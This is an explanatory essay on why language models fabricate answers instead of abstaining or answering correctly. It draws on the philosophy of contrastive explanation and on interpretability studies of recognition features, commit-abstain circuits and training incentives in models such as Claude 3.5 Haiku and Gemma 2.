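# Why a language model fabricated an answer: compared with abstaining, and compared with answering correctly

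## What does it mean to ask why a model fabricated an answer rather than doing something else?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, then tune them to answer questions as an assistant. Sometimes a model hallucinates, or fabricates, which means it gives a false answer without expressing uncertainty. A model can also abstain by declining to answer for lack of knowledge, with a reply such as "I don't know". Abstaining differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model may well have the information but withholds it.

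Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a typical fabrication in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy had no part in it.

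Someone who asks "why did it do that?" about this reply may want to know why the model did not say that it didn't know, or why it did not name a paper that Karpathy did write, such as "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions". Lindsey and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and focused on the first question. They found the choice of title unsurprising, because a model that has committed to answering will make "as plausible a guess as possible", and Karpathy is known for deep learning. They wanted to explain why the model failed to recognise that it did not confidently know the answer. Other people could reasonably care more about the title. For example, a librarian looking for Karpathy's papers gains little from "I don't know" if the model could have named a correct one.

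### Explanations that depend on a comparison

Philosophers call a question of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. What happened is the fact, and the alternative is the foil. Fred Dretske pointed out in 1972 that stressing a different word in a sentence changes what the sentence contrasts, and later writers applied this to explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen uses the example of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is that he hands the apple back to Eve, but not if the foil is that he eats some other fruit in the garden, which presumably would also have fed him. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and to Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling. He calls the set of alternatives the contrast class and notes that context usually supplies it. Two people can therefore give different answers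 to what sounds like the same question and both be right.

Fixing the foil does not settle which facts count as a good answer. Hansson proposed that an answer is good if it makes the fact more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Van Fraassen objected that nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so "he took vitamin C" passes this test as an explanation of recovery even if the vitamin has no effect.

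A causal requirement avoids this problem. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Peter Lipton (1990) defended the view that to explain something is to give information about its causes, and he added the difference condition, a rule for choosing which causes to cite. Tim Miller (2018) quotes the condition in *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach*: to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite "a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event" on the side of the foil, Q. A cause of P that has a counterpart on the foil's side therefore does not explain the contrast, however much it contributed to P.

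Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, applies the rule to a famine in India. Suppose the famine comes in a year of drought, and the government has never built up food reserves. The drought and the lack of reserves are both causes. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, because there were no reserves in those years either. The lack of reserves explains why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought. The famine and its history are the same in both cases, but changing the foil changes what the two sides share, and so changes the correct explanation.

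Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that this machinery is unnecessary because "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q". On that view, one explains P in the ordinary way and then notes that P excludes Q. A single account of why Haiku wrote that title would then answer both questions, since a reply that offers the ImageNet paper as its one answer is neither an abstention nor a correct answer. Lipton replies that in many contrasts the fact does not exclude the foil. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from developing paresis too, but we can still explain the contrast by the fact that only Smith had syphilis. Temple's reading also fails when fact and foil do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race after taking steroids. The steroids explain why he won rather than Christie, who took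 none, but not why he won rather than Williams, who took the same drug. If explaining the win and ruling out the loser were enough, the steroids would explain both contrasts equally well.

We can accept more of Temple's view than Lipton does and still treat the questions about Haiku as distinct. "It answered and did not abstain" is a different conjunction from "it gave a false title and not a true one", and evidence about what caused one need not be evidence about what caused the other.

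David Lewis offered a rival rule, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. His example was his visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. The same problem arises with language models. Haiku has a push towards naming a sport whenever the question is about sport, and Lindsey and colleagues found that push even in a case where the model abstained because a stronger push towards an apology outweighed it. Since the push is present both when the model answers and when it abstains, it cannot explain why the model answered rather than abstained.

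The foil also narrows a vague question. Haiku could have done countless things other than name the ImageNet paper, such as naming another wrong paper or asking which Karpathy the user meant. Garfinkel called a specific foil a "limited negation" because it picks out one way the fact might not have occurred. Lipton adds that a foil holds constant everything the two cases have in common, including things the questioner doesn't know about. But there is rarely a single causal difference between fact and foil, and one problem he leaves open is what to do when several differences reinforce or counteract each other. This matters a good deal here because two runs of a language model on two different names will differ in a very large number of internal values.

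Some philosophers think causation itself involves a contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Jonathan Schaffer (2005) treats causation as a relation with four places: one event rather than an alternative causes one effect rather than another. Defenders of the older view, on which causation relates only a cause and an effect, reply that whether one event caused another does not depend on who is asking or what they have in mind. Research on fabricated answers does not need to settle this dispute, but Schaffer's form is useful for reading experiments. The claim "This component causes hallucination" is incomplete without a description of what the component did in the comparison case and what the model produced there.

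Research on artificial intelligence took up these ideas in the late 2010s. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work by philosophers and psychologists on everyday explanation and reported that people choose among many causes by looking at the difference between fact and foil. His later paper restates the idea for structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and the equations that link them. Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions, whose foil did not happen, from bi-factual questions, which compare two things that both happened. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) reviews his conditions for explanations that answer counterfactual questions. The fact must occur and the foil must not, and the cited causes need to cover only those parts of the complete causes that bear on both. A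 final clause expresses Lipton's difference condition. "Why did Haiku name a paper rather than say that it didn't know?" is a counterfactual question. "Why did it name a paper for Karpathy but abstain for somebody else?" is bi-factual, and an investigator can observe both outcomes.

### Three outcomes and the boundaries between them

A model can respond to a factual question by answering correctly, answering wrongly, or abstaining. Some replies are harder to classify because the model answers only part of the question or hedges a guess. A hedged wrong answer still counts as wrong, although it is not a hallucination.

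Asking why a model fabricated an answer rather than saying "I don't know" contrasts answering with abstaining, so correct and wrong answers are grouped together. If the alternative is the true answer instead, the contrast is between wrong and correct answers, and abstentions are left out. This second contrast is impossible when a question has no true answer, such as a question about the career of a person who never existed.

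Three prompts that Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku show how the difference condition sorts causes by these lines. The first was the Karpathy question. The second asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author less famous than Karpathy, and the model replied that it could not confidently name one. The third asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered "Basketball".

| Question about | Name registers as familiar | Model has the answer | Reply |
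|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's papers | yes, though weakly | apparently not | false title |
| Batson's papers | no | apparently not | abstention |
| Jordan's sport | yes | yes | correct |

This case has the same structure as the famine example. The familiarity of Karpathy's name can explain why the model answered about him but abstained about Batson. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, because the model didn't know either man's papers. It can explain why the model answered wrongly about Karpathy but correctly about Jordan, since both names were familiar. "It made something up because it didn't know" is therefore a poor answer to someone who asks why the model didn't abstain.

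This is only a sketch. The Jordan question is about a sport and the other two are about publications, so comparing them varies more than one thing. The "apparently not" beside Karpathy's name is also an inference from the reply. A model can have a fact stored that a particular way of asking doesn't elicit. If Haiku had the title of a real Karpathy paper stored but the question didn't elicit it, the wrong title would reflect a failure to retrieve the fact rather than its absence.

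The choice of foil also has practical consequences. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would be little help to the owner, because many of them are also needed for the car to run normally, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. Asking why the car smokes rather than running normally leads the owner to the part that needs repair. Similarly, whatever makes a language model answer rather than abstain contributes to its correct answers as well as its fabrications, so weakening it should reduce both.

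### What there is to measure inside a model

Experiments on these questions use a small technical vocabulary. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. It follows that for any two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂,

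ln(p₁ / p₂) = z₁ − z₂.

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, because the scores of all other tokens cancel out. If the first token's score is 2 higher, that token is about seven times as probable as the second. The difference is therefore already a contrastive quantity, with the first token as the fact and the second as the foil.

The relevant difference for the choice between answering and abstaining is the commit-abstain margin, which is the score of the model's strongest answer-opening token minus that of its strongest abstention-opening token, measured before the model writes anything. When the margin is positive, the model is more likely to open with an answer. Haiku opened its reply about Karpathy with "One" and its reply about Batson with "I", the start of "I apologize". A false title and a true one compete later, after the model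 has written "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is". This word order does not prove that the model decides whether to answer before it chooses a title. When Haiku wrote rhyming verse, Lindsey and colleagues found candidates for the last word of a line in its internal activity before it had written the line's first word.

Two groups built explanation methods on such comparisons. In 2021 Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of a classifier's internal representation that separates two chosen labels, then asking which input features affect that part. In 2022 Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig applied a similar idea to language models, measuring how each input word raises the score of the model's predicted token relative to a foil, another token that the investigator chooses. In their experiments, changing the foil could change which words had the most influence, as the philosophers'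 examples suggest.

A model turns the incoming text into scores through a series of layers. Lindsey and colleagues describe two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. The layers compute a long list of numbers at every position, and these numbers are the model's internal activity, or activations. Single units, called "neurons", are poor things to study because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons.

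Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a pattern across many of its numbers, that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of input or output. For example, a known-entity feature is active when the model recognises a name as one it has facts about. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network. Researchers train it to rebuild the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a very long list of directions, then label each entry by reading the texts on which it is active. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, a "cross-layer transcoder" with 30 million features, which imperfectly stands in for part of the model while they trace how one feature affects another. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published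 cases are a biased sample.

A feature that is active during a fabrication may play no part in causing it, so researchers test its role by changing the model's internal activity. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in that activity to change what the model does. Haiku completes the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, Haiku completed it with "Sacramento". In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether a chosen output measure changes.

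Lipton wrote that the ideal experiment would compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without the disease. Nobody can observe the second Smith, so we compare Smith with Jones instead. Interventions of this kind on a language model come closer to the ideal, because the experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one internal quantity altered and everything before it unchanged. The experimenter still has to fill Schaffer's four places. A patch from a run in which the model abstained makes a different comparison from a patch from a run in which it answered correctly, and a change in the commit-abstain margin doesn't show whether the false title became more or less likely relative to a true one.

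A reply also has earlier causes in training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, which includes what Lindsey and colleagues call finetuning, developers adjust the model to behave as a helpful assistant. To show what each stage contributes, the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the markers that indicate a conversation with an assistant. The model continued with "Pickleball". A sentence of that form usually ends with the name of a sport, and the model had nothing else to go on. When they asked it the question in an assistant conversation, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure of that name. Both replies came from the same finished model, so post-training had evidently taught it to abstain without removing its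 tendency to guess.

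## What inside the model makes it answer rather than abstain?

Haiku responded with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin's sport in an assistant conversation, but guessed "Pickleball" outside one. To find out why, Lindsey and colleagues examined the model just before it wrote "I", the first word of the apology. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt raise or lower each other's activation and the scores of possible next tokens.

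Such a graph describes a "replacement model" (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*), in which the cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the multi-layer perceptrons. Because the graph does not describe Haiku directly, Lindsey and colleagues use it only as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

### A default that familiar names suppress

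In the graph for the Batkin question, the pathway towards "I apologize" outweighed the push towards naming a sport. A group of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" was at the centre of the "I apologize" pathway. In other texts, these features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information.

The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active in almost any assistant conversation, so Haiku leans towards abstaining by default, whatever the question. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default too. A generic feature for first names helps to activate these, so Haiku treats a name as unfamiliar unless something else in the model indicates otherwise.

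If abstaining is the default, then the model needs some way of overriding it when it does have an answer. The graph for Michael Jordan's sport suggests how this happens:

1. The conversation format activates the "can't answer" features, and the presence of a name activates the "unknown name" features.
2. The words "Michael Jordan" activate features specific to him.
3. Those features activate known-entity features and a related group called "known answer" features.
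4. The known-entity and "known answer" features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. The push towards an apology weakens, and the model names a sport.

Separate pathways give "basketball" its high score. One runs from the features for Jordan to basketball, and another runs from the word "sport" in the question to sports in general.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by raising or suppressing groups of features while the model processed each question.

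| Question about | Change to the model's activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | raise known-entity and "known answer" features | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | suppress "known answer" features | sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | raise "unknown name" features | still does not abstain |
| Batson's papers | raise "known answer" features | fabricates a paper |
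| Karpathy's papers | strongly suppress known-entity and "known answer" features | eventually abstains |

In the Batkin experiment, an artificial signal of recognition was enough to make the model fabricate an answer instead of abstaining. That signal explains little about the content of the answer. The features contained no information about Batkin, and the model picked a sport more or less at random.

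In the experiment on Jordan's name, raising the "unknown name" features did not produce an apology, which counts against the simplest version of the account, in which those features are enough to trigger one. The other changes had interesting effects only when they were very large compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

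### Why Karpathy's name set off an answer

For Josh Batson, none of the "known answer" features found in the Jordan experiment were active, and the model abstained by default. For Andrej Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features enough for the model to open with "One notable paper". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model abstained.

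So the model answered the question about Karpathy instead of abstaining because his name activated features that are normally active when the model has an answer. Recognising him was not a mistake, but the mechanism seems to have responded to that familiarity as it would if the model could answer this particular question about him.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The features might reflect some deeper awareness of what the model can recall, or just a guess based on how famous the person is. Karpathy's case fits the second explanation better, because a guess based on fame would produce the same error.

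The case study shows that this mechanism operated on a few prompts in one model, but not how many fabrications arise this way. The graphs also can't explain why Haiku drew on some earlier words more than others, because the replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. Experiments on another model suggest that recognition affects these patterns.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

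In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They reproduced the results in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

To find names that the model had facts about, they first took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts about each, and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or a failure to recall a stored fact could put an entity in the wrong group.

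Next they used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity at the last token of each name into features. They gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active).

A score of 1 would mean a feature was active on every known entity and no unknown one. For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that worked for more than one kind of entity, they chose those whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. The best ones were in the model's middle layers. One known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the corresponding unknown-entity feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

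This labelling helps explain the Karpathy case. An entity counted as known if the model had two facts about it, so a feature that tracks the label can be active even when the model lacks the fact a user asks for.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model, which Google had trained to abstain where appropriate. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding one of the two directions to its activity, at the end of each entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model abstain on almost 100% of the questions in all four categories. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the abstention rate only slightly. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, abstentions fell sharply.

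Individual replies show that adding these directions can make the model either abstain or answer. When asked where LeBron James was born, the model normally answered "Akron, Ohio", but with the unknown-entity direction added, it replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces. When asked for the birth date of the invented player Wilson Brown, it normally abstained, but with the known-entity direction added, it called him a professional baseball player and said he was born on August 1, 1994.

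The steering added a direction about twice the size of the activity already there, so the near-total abstention shows more about what the direction can do than about what it normally does. Removing the direction from the weights is better evidence about its normal role, because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama. Still, adding ten random features at the same strength gave a baseline, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as general disruption.

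These directions affect the chat model even though Ferrando and colleagues found them with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. They suggest that the later training reused an existing mechanism. If so, teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar names would require only a new link from existing recognition features to phrases such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access".

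Before that, the model seems to have used recognition to help control its recall of facts. When the model completes a sentence about a film, certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) fetch facts from the position of the film's name. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even when the name was familiar, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Steering with the unknown-entity direction can therefore hinder the recall of facts as well as promote abstention.

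The model's reports of what it knew were less reliable than these features. It leaned towards "Yes" when asked "Are you sure you know the player...?", even for unknown entities. Steering with the recognition directions shifted this lean as expected, but only slightly for unknown names.

### Detecting a problem without abstaining

In the cases so far, the model fabricated because a recognition signal was on when it should have been off. The model might also have an accurate warning signal but answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found a hint of this in the chat version of a related model, Gemma 2B. They excluded its abstentions and compared its correct answers with its wrong ones. One feature, which is also active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, partly predicted which answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 73.2. AUROC measures how well a score ranks one group above another,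 where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a clearer example. It finds a single direction in the model's activity that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones, but this direction lowers the scores of tokens that open an abstention. The part of the activity along this direction is also small. The rest, dominated by a tendency to copy the invented name, is typically about twelve times as large. When the question is "Capital of Norlandia?", a readout from a late layer gives about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the name, though a reply that opens with "Norlandia" could still go on to point out that the place doesn't exist.

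### Measuring the choice before the first word

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models for what they call "unsupported commitment", where a model gives a substantive answer even though its internal activity contains signs that the question is unanswerable. They describe it as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

Their measure is the commit-abstain margin defined earlier. If z_c(x) is the score of the strongest answer-opening token on a question x, and z_a(x) that of the strongest abstention-opening token, the margin is

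Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x).

A margin of exactly zero counts as a preference to answer. In one of their examples, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Under the probability formula given earlier, this means the strongest answer-opening token was about 26 times as probable as the strongest abstention-opening token.

To decide which tokens open an abstention, Nguyen and colleagues ran all ten models on 1,000 unanswerable questions that they did not use elsewhere. They collected the first tokens of replies that followed a standard abstention pattern, and human annotators checked the result. This left 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token in the vocabulary counts as commitment.

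The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases on average, even though a first token can be ambiguous, since "I" can also open an answer such as "I think it was Sydney". Most of the mismatches were replies that began with something substantive and then reversed course.

The models had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

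- KUQ asks about matters that nobody can settle, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 asks about a passage of text, and its unanswerable questions are plausible ones that the passage doesn't support.
- MuSiQue requires the model to combine several documents, and its unanswerable questions come with one of those documents missing.

The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and was above chance (0.5) in all of them. But on average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

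These models also made the opposite mistake about as often, abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions in the half kept for testing. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B answered fewer than 2% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on 74% of the answerable ones. A general tendency to commit to an answer too readily can't explain that pattern. The models distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions imperfectly, and how readily each model answered depended on the benchmark.

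### Finding the components that set the margin

Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its token scores from the final total. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it splits into a sum of contributions:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x).

Here v_k(x) is the contribution of component k, an attention head or a multi-layer perceptron, and κ(x) is the remainder. A positive contribution pushes directly towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. A single component can dominate the sum. In one case study, Llama 3B had a margin of 7.94 on an unanswerable question about multiple sclerosis, and one perceptron in layer 19 contributed 8.27, more than the whole margin.

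Direct contributions miss any influence that passes through later components. In Haiku, for example, recognition features had part of their effect by suppressing "can't answer" features. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 candidate components per model. The gate multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the gates, in three steps:

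1. Set the gates so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that setting, continue training with an added pressure to open every gate.
3. Starting again from the same setting, continue with an added pressure to close every gate.

If a component doesn't matter, its gate follows the pressure both times. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close it, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open it. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept components that received the same label at least eight times.

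The paper calls the selected components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The sum of κ(x) and the circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases. Most of the exceptions were questions on which the margin was close to zero.

The labels are easy to misread. The training favours components that widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component's label depends on which kind of question it contributes more to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards answering both kinds, and more strongly on the questions where it should abstain, but the procedure labels it abstention-promoting. By the same rule, a component that lowered the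 margin only on unanswerable questions would be labelled commitment-promoting.

### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues summarise the circuit's behaviour as a build-up of commitment that later signals fail to correct. They compared unanswerable questions that the model answered with ones on which it abstained. In both groups, contributions towards answering accumulated over the first 80% of the layers. The total then fell steeply below zero when the model abstained, but when the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before falling.

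The components' positions loosely fit this picture. By 60% of the way through the layers, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models. But the typical distance between the two types varied a good deal. On average, abstention-promoting components came later by 14% of the model's depth in Llama 8B and by only 2% in Gemma 4B.

Removing components gave results that are harder to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of all test questions flipped from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipped the other way. Two models account for this difference, so it doesn't show that the components restrain answering in general. In Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, about half of all questions flipped towards answering. Across the other eight models, a little over 9% flipped in each direction.

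Removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more. On average, 31.7% of questions flipped from abstaining to answering, and 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for the same number of random components. This fits how the labels work, since some "commitment-promoting" components may be the ones that lower the margin on unanswerable questions. But it also means the circuit doesn't simply divide into components that promote answering and components that suppress it.

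The effects of amplifying components fit their labels better. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied components' outputs by factors from 1.5 to 1,000. At factors up to 3, amplifying commitment-promoting components cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions and raised wrongful answers from 29.6% to 41.8% of unanswerable ones. Amplifying abstention-promoting components had roughly the opposite effect, cutting wrongful answers to 19.7% and raising wrongful abstentions to 41.5%.

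The symmetry disappeared at larger amplification factors. Amplifying commitment-promoting components a thousandfold reduced wrongful abstentions to below 2% in nine of the ten models. Amplifying abstention-promoting components by the same factor did not eliminate wrongful answers in any model, and in eight the rate returned to about its unamplified level. The models rescale their activity to a standard size between layers, so a hugely amplified component overwhelms everything that came before it. Nguyen and colleagues treat this amplification as a test of what each component can do alone, and conclude that commitment-promoting components can drive an answer by themselves, while abstention-promoting ones can only correct and cannot guarantee an abstention.

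The measure may produce some of this asymmetry. Only 17 tokens in a vocabulary of many thousands count as abstaining. If extreme amplification scrambles the model's activity and makes an arbitrary token the most likely, the margin will almost certainly record a commitment. Amplifying random components to the same degree would help show how much of the effect comes from scrambling. This concern applies less to the results at moderate amplification factors.

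The build-up of commitment also seems to conflict with the account of Haiku, in which the model abstains by default and recognition overrides this. The two accounts rest on different evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced how features affect one another on a few questions about named people, whereas Nguyen and colleagues added up contributions to the final scores over thousands of questions, many of which involve a missing passage rather than an unfamiliar name. Developers also train their models differently, and experiments on the small model Qwen3-1.7B suggest that it answers by default, so it is unsafe to assume that all models have the same default.

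### Using the circuit to decide when to abstain

If the circuit contains information that the final margin loses, another program might use it to better decide whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. Its inputs are the contributions of the circuit's components, between 16 and 64 numbers per question, plus a few summary statistics. It outputs an estimated probability that the question is answerable, and the model abstains if this falls below a threshold.

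The rule "abstain when the margin is negative" made the right choice on 69.2% of test questions, and the trained policy did so on 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only about 69%, so the gain depended on which components the network used. A linear model using the same inputs as the trained policy gained 10.6 points, so much of the gain did not require complicated processing. The trained policy gained about 22 points on KUQ and 7 or 8 on the other two benchmarks. On two sets of questions it had not trained on, its average gain was 6.9 points.

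Roughly four fifths of the 12.2-point gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. The policy wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Half of the test questions were answerable, so the reported averages imply that wrongful answers fell only from about 30% to about 25% of unanswerable questions. The improvement is useful, but fabrication fell less than the headline figure might suggest.

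### What the margin cannot distinguish

The margin does not distinguish a fabricated answer from a correct one. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and the leading tokens are "Sydney" with a score of 10, "Canberra" with 9 and "I" with 7. The margin is 3, and the model's most likely reply is wrong. If the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra" were swapped, the margin would still be 3, but the most likely reply would be correct.

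A positive margin on an unanswerable question doesn't mean the reply is false, either. The question about multiple sclerosis was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of patients. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can. The benchmark labels the question unanswerable because it concerns an open research problem, so the reply counts as unsupported commitment, but many readers would find it reasonable. According to a passage on a Scottish election, many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament. The question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This overstates the passage a little, but it is closer to correcting the question's false premise than to inventing an answer.

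Nguyen and colleagues study commitment on unanswerable questions and explicitly exclude wrong answers to questions that do have an answer. The Karpathy question has an answer, so their claims don't cover the model's wrong answer to it.

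## What in training makes models answer rather than abstain?

Training shapes both a model's recognition features and its commit-abstain margin. Researchers have proposed two main reasons why training would favour answering over abstaining. One is that developers score models so that a guess may earn credit but an abstention cannot. The other is that models learn from example answers, many of which state facts the model had not learned.

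*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of the scoring argument, which explains why a model guesses when it could have said "I don't know". The paper also makes a separate argument about pretraining, which mostly explains why a model states something false when it could have stated the truth.

### Why imitating text produces false statements

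A base model gives every possible piece of text a probability. Kalai and colleagues consider a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. They show that even if the training text contains no errors, a model that imitates it well will still generate some.

They do this by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

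rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Half the test statements are valid and half are errors, so twice the sorting error rate equals the share of valid text the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.
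2. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no larger than the probability that it generates one of them.
3. The share of valid text it rejects is within δ of the share of its own output that lies below the threshold. That output consists of errors and of valid statements, and the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|.
4. Adding these together, twice the sorting error rate is at most the rate of generated errors plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

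The bound is especially strong for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, a sorter can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and its error rate is close to one half. The bound then implies that when a calibrated model gives a date for such a person, the date will nearly always be wrong.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its training loss. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some replies over others.

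For facts that follow no pattern, the bound takes a form that depends on counting. Let the singleton rate be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained on N examples is at least

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise this with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms make that figure approximate. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula guarantees about 18.9% with a billion examples, but only 7.7% with a million.

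A model can memorise a fact from one appearance, so it does not necessarily get the facts it saw once wrong. The errors in the theorem come from facts the model never saw. The singleton rate matters because it helps estimate how many of those there are. The estimate is due to Alan Turing, and it implies that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all.

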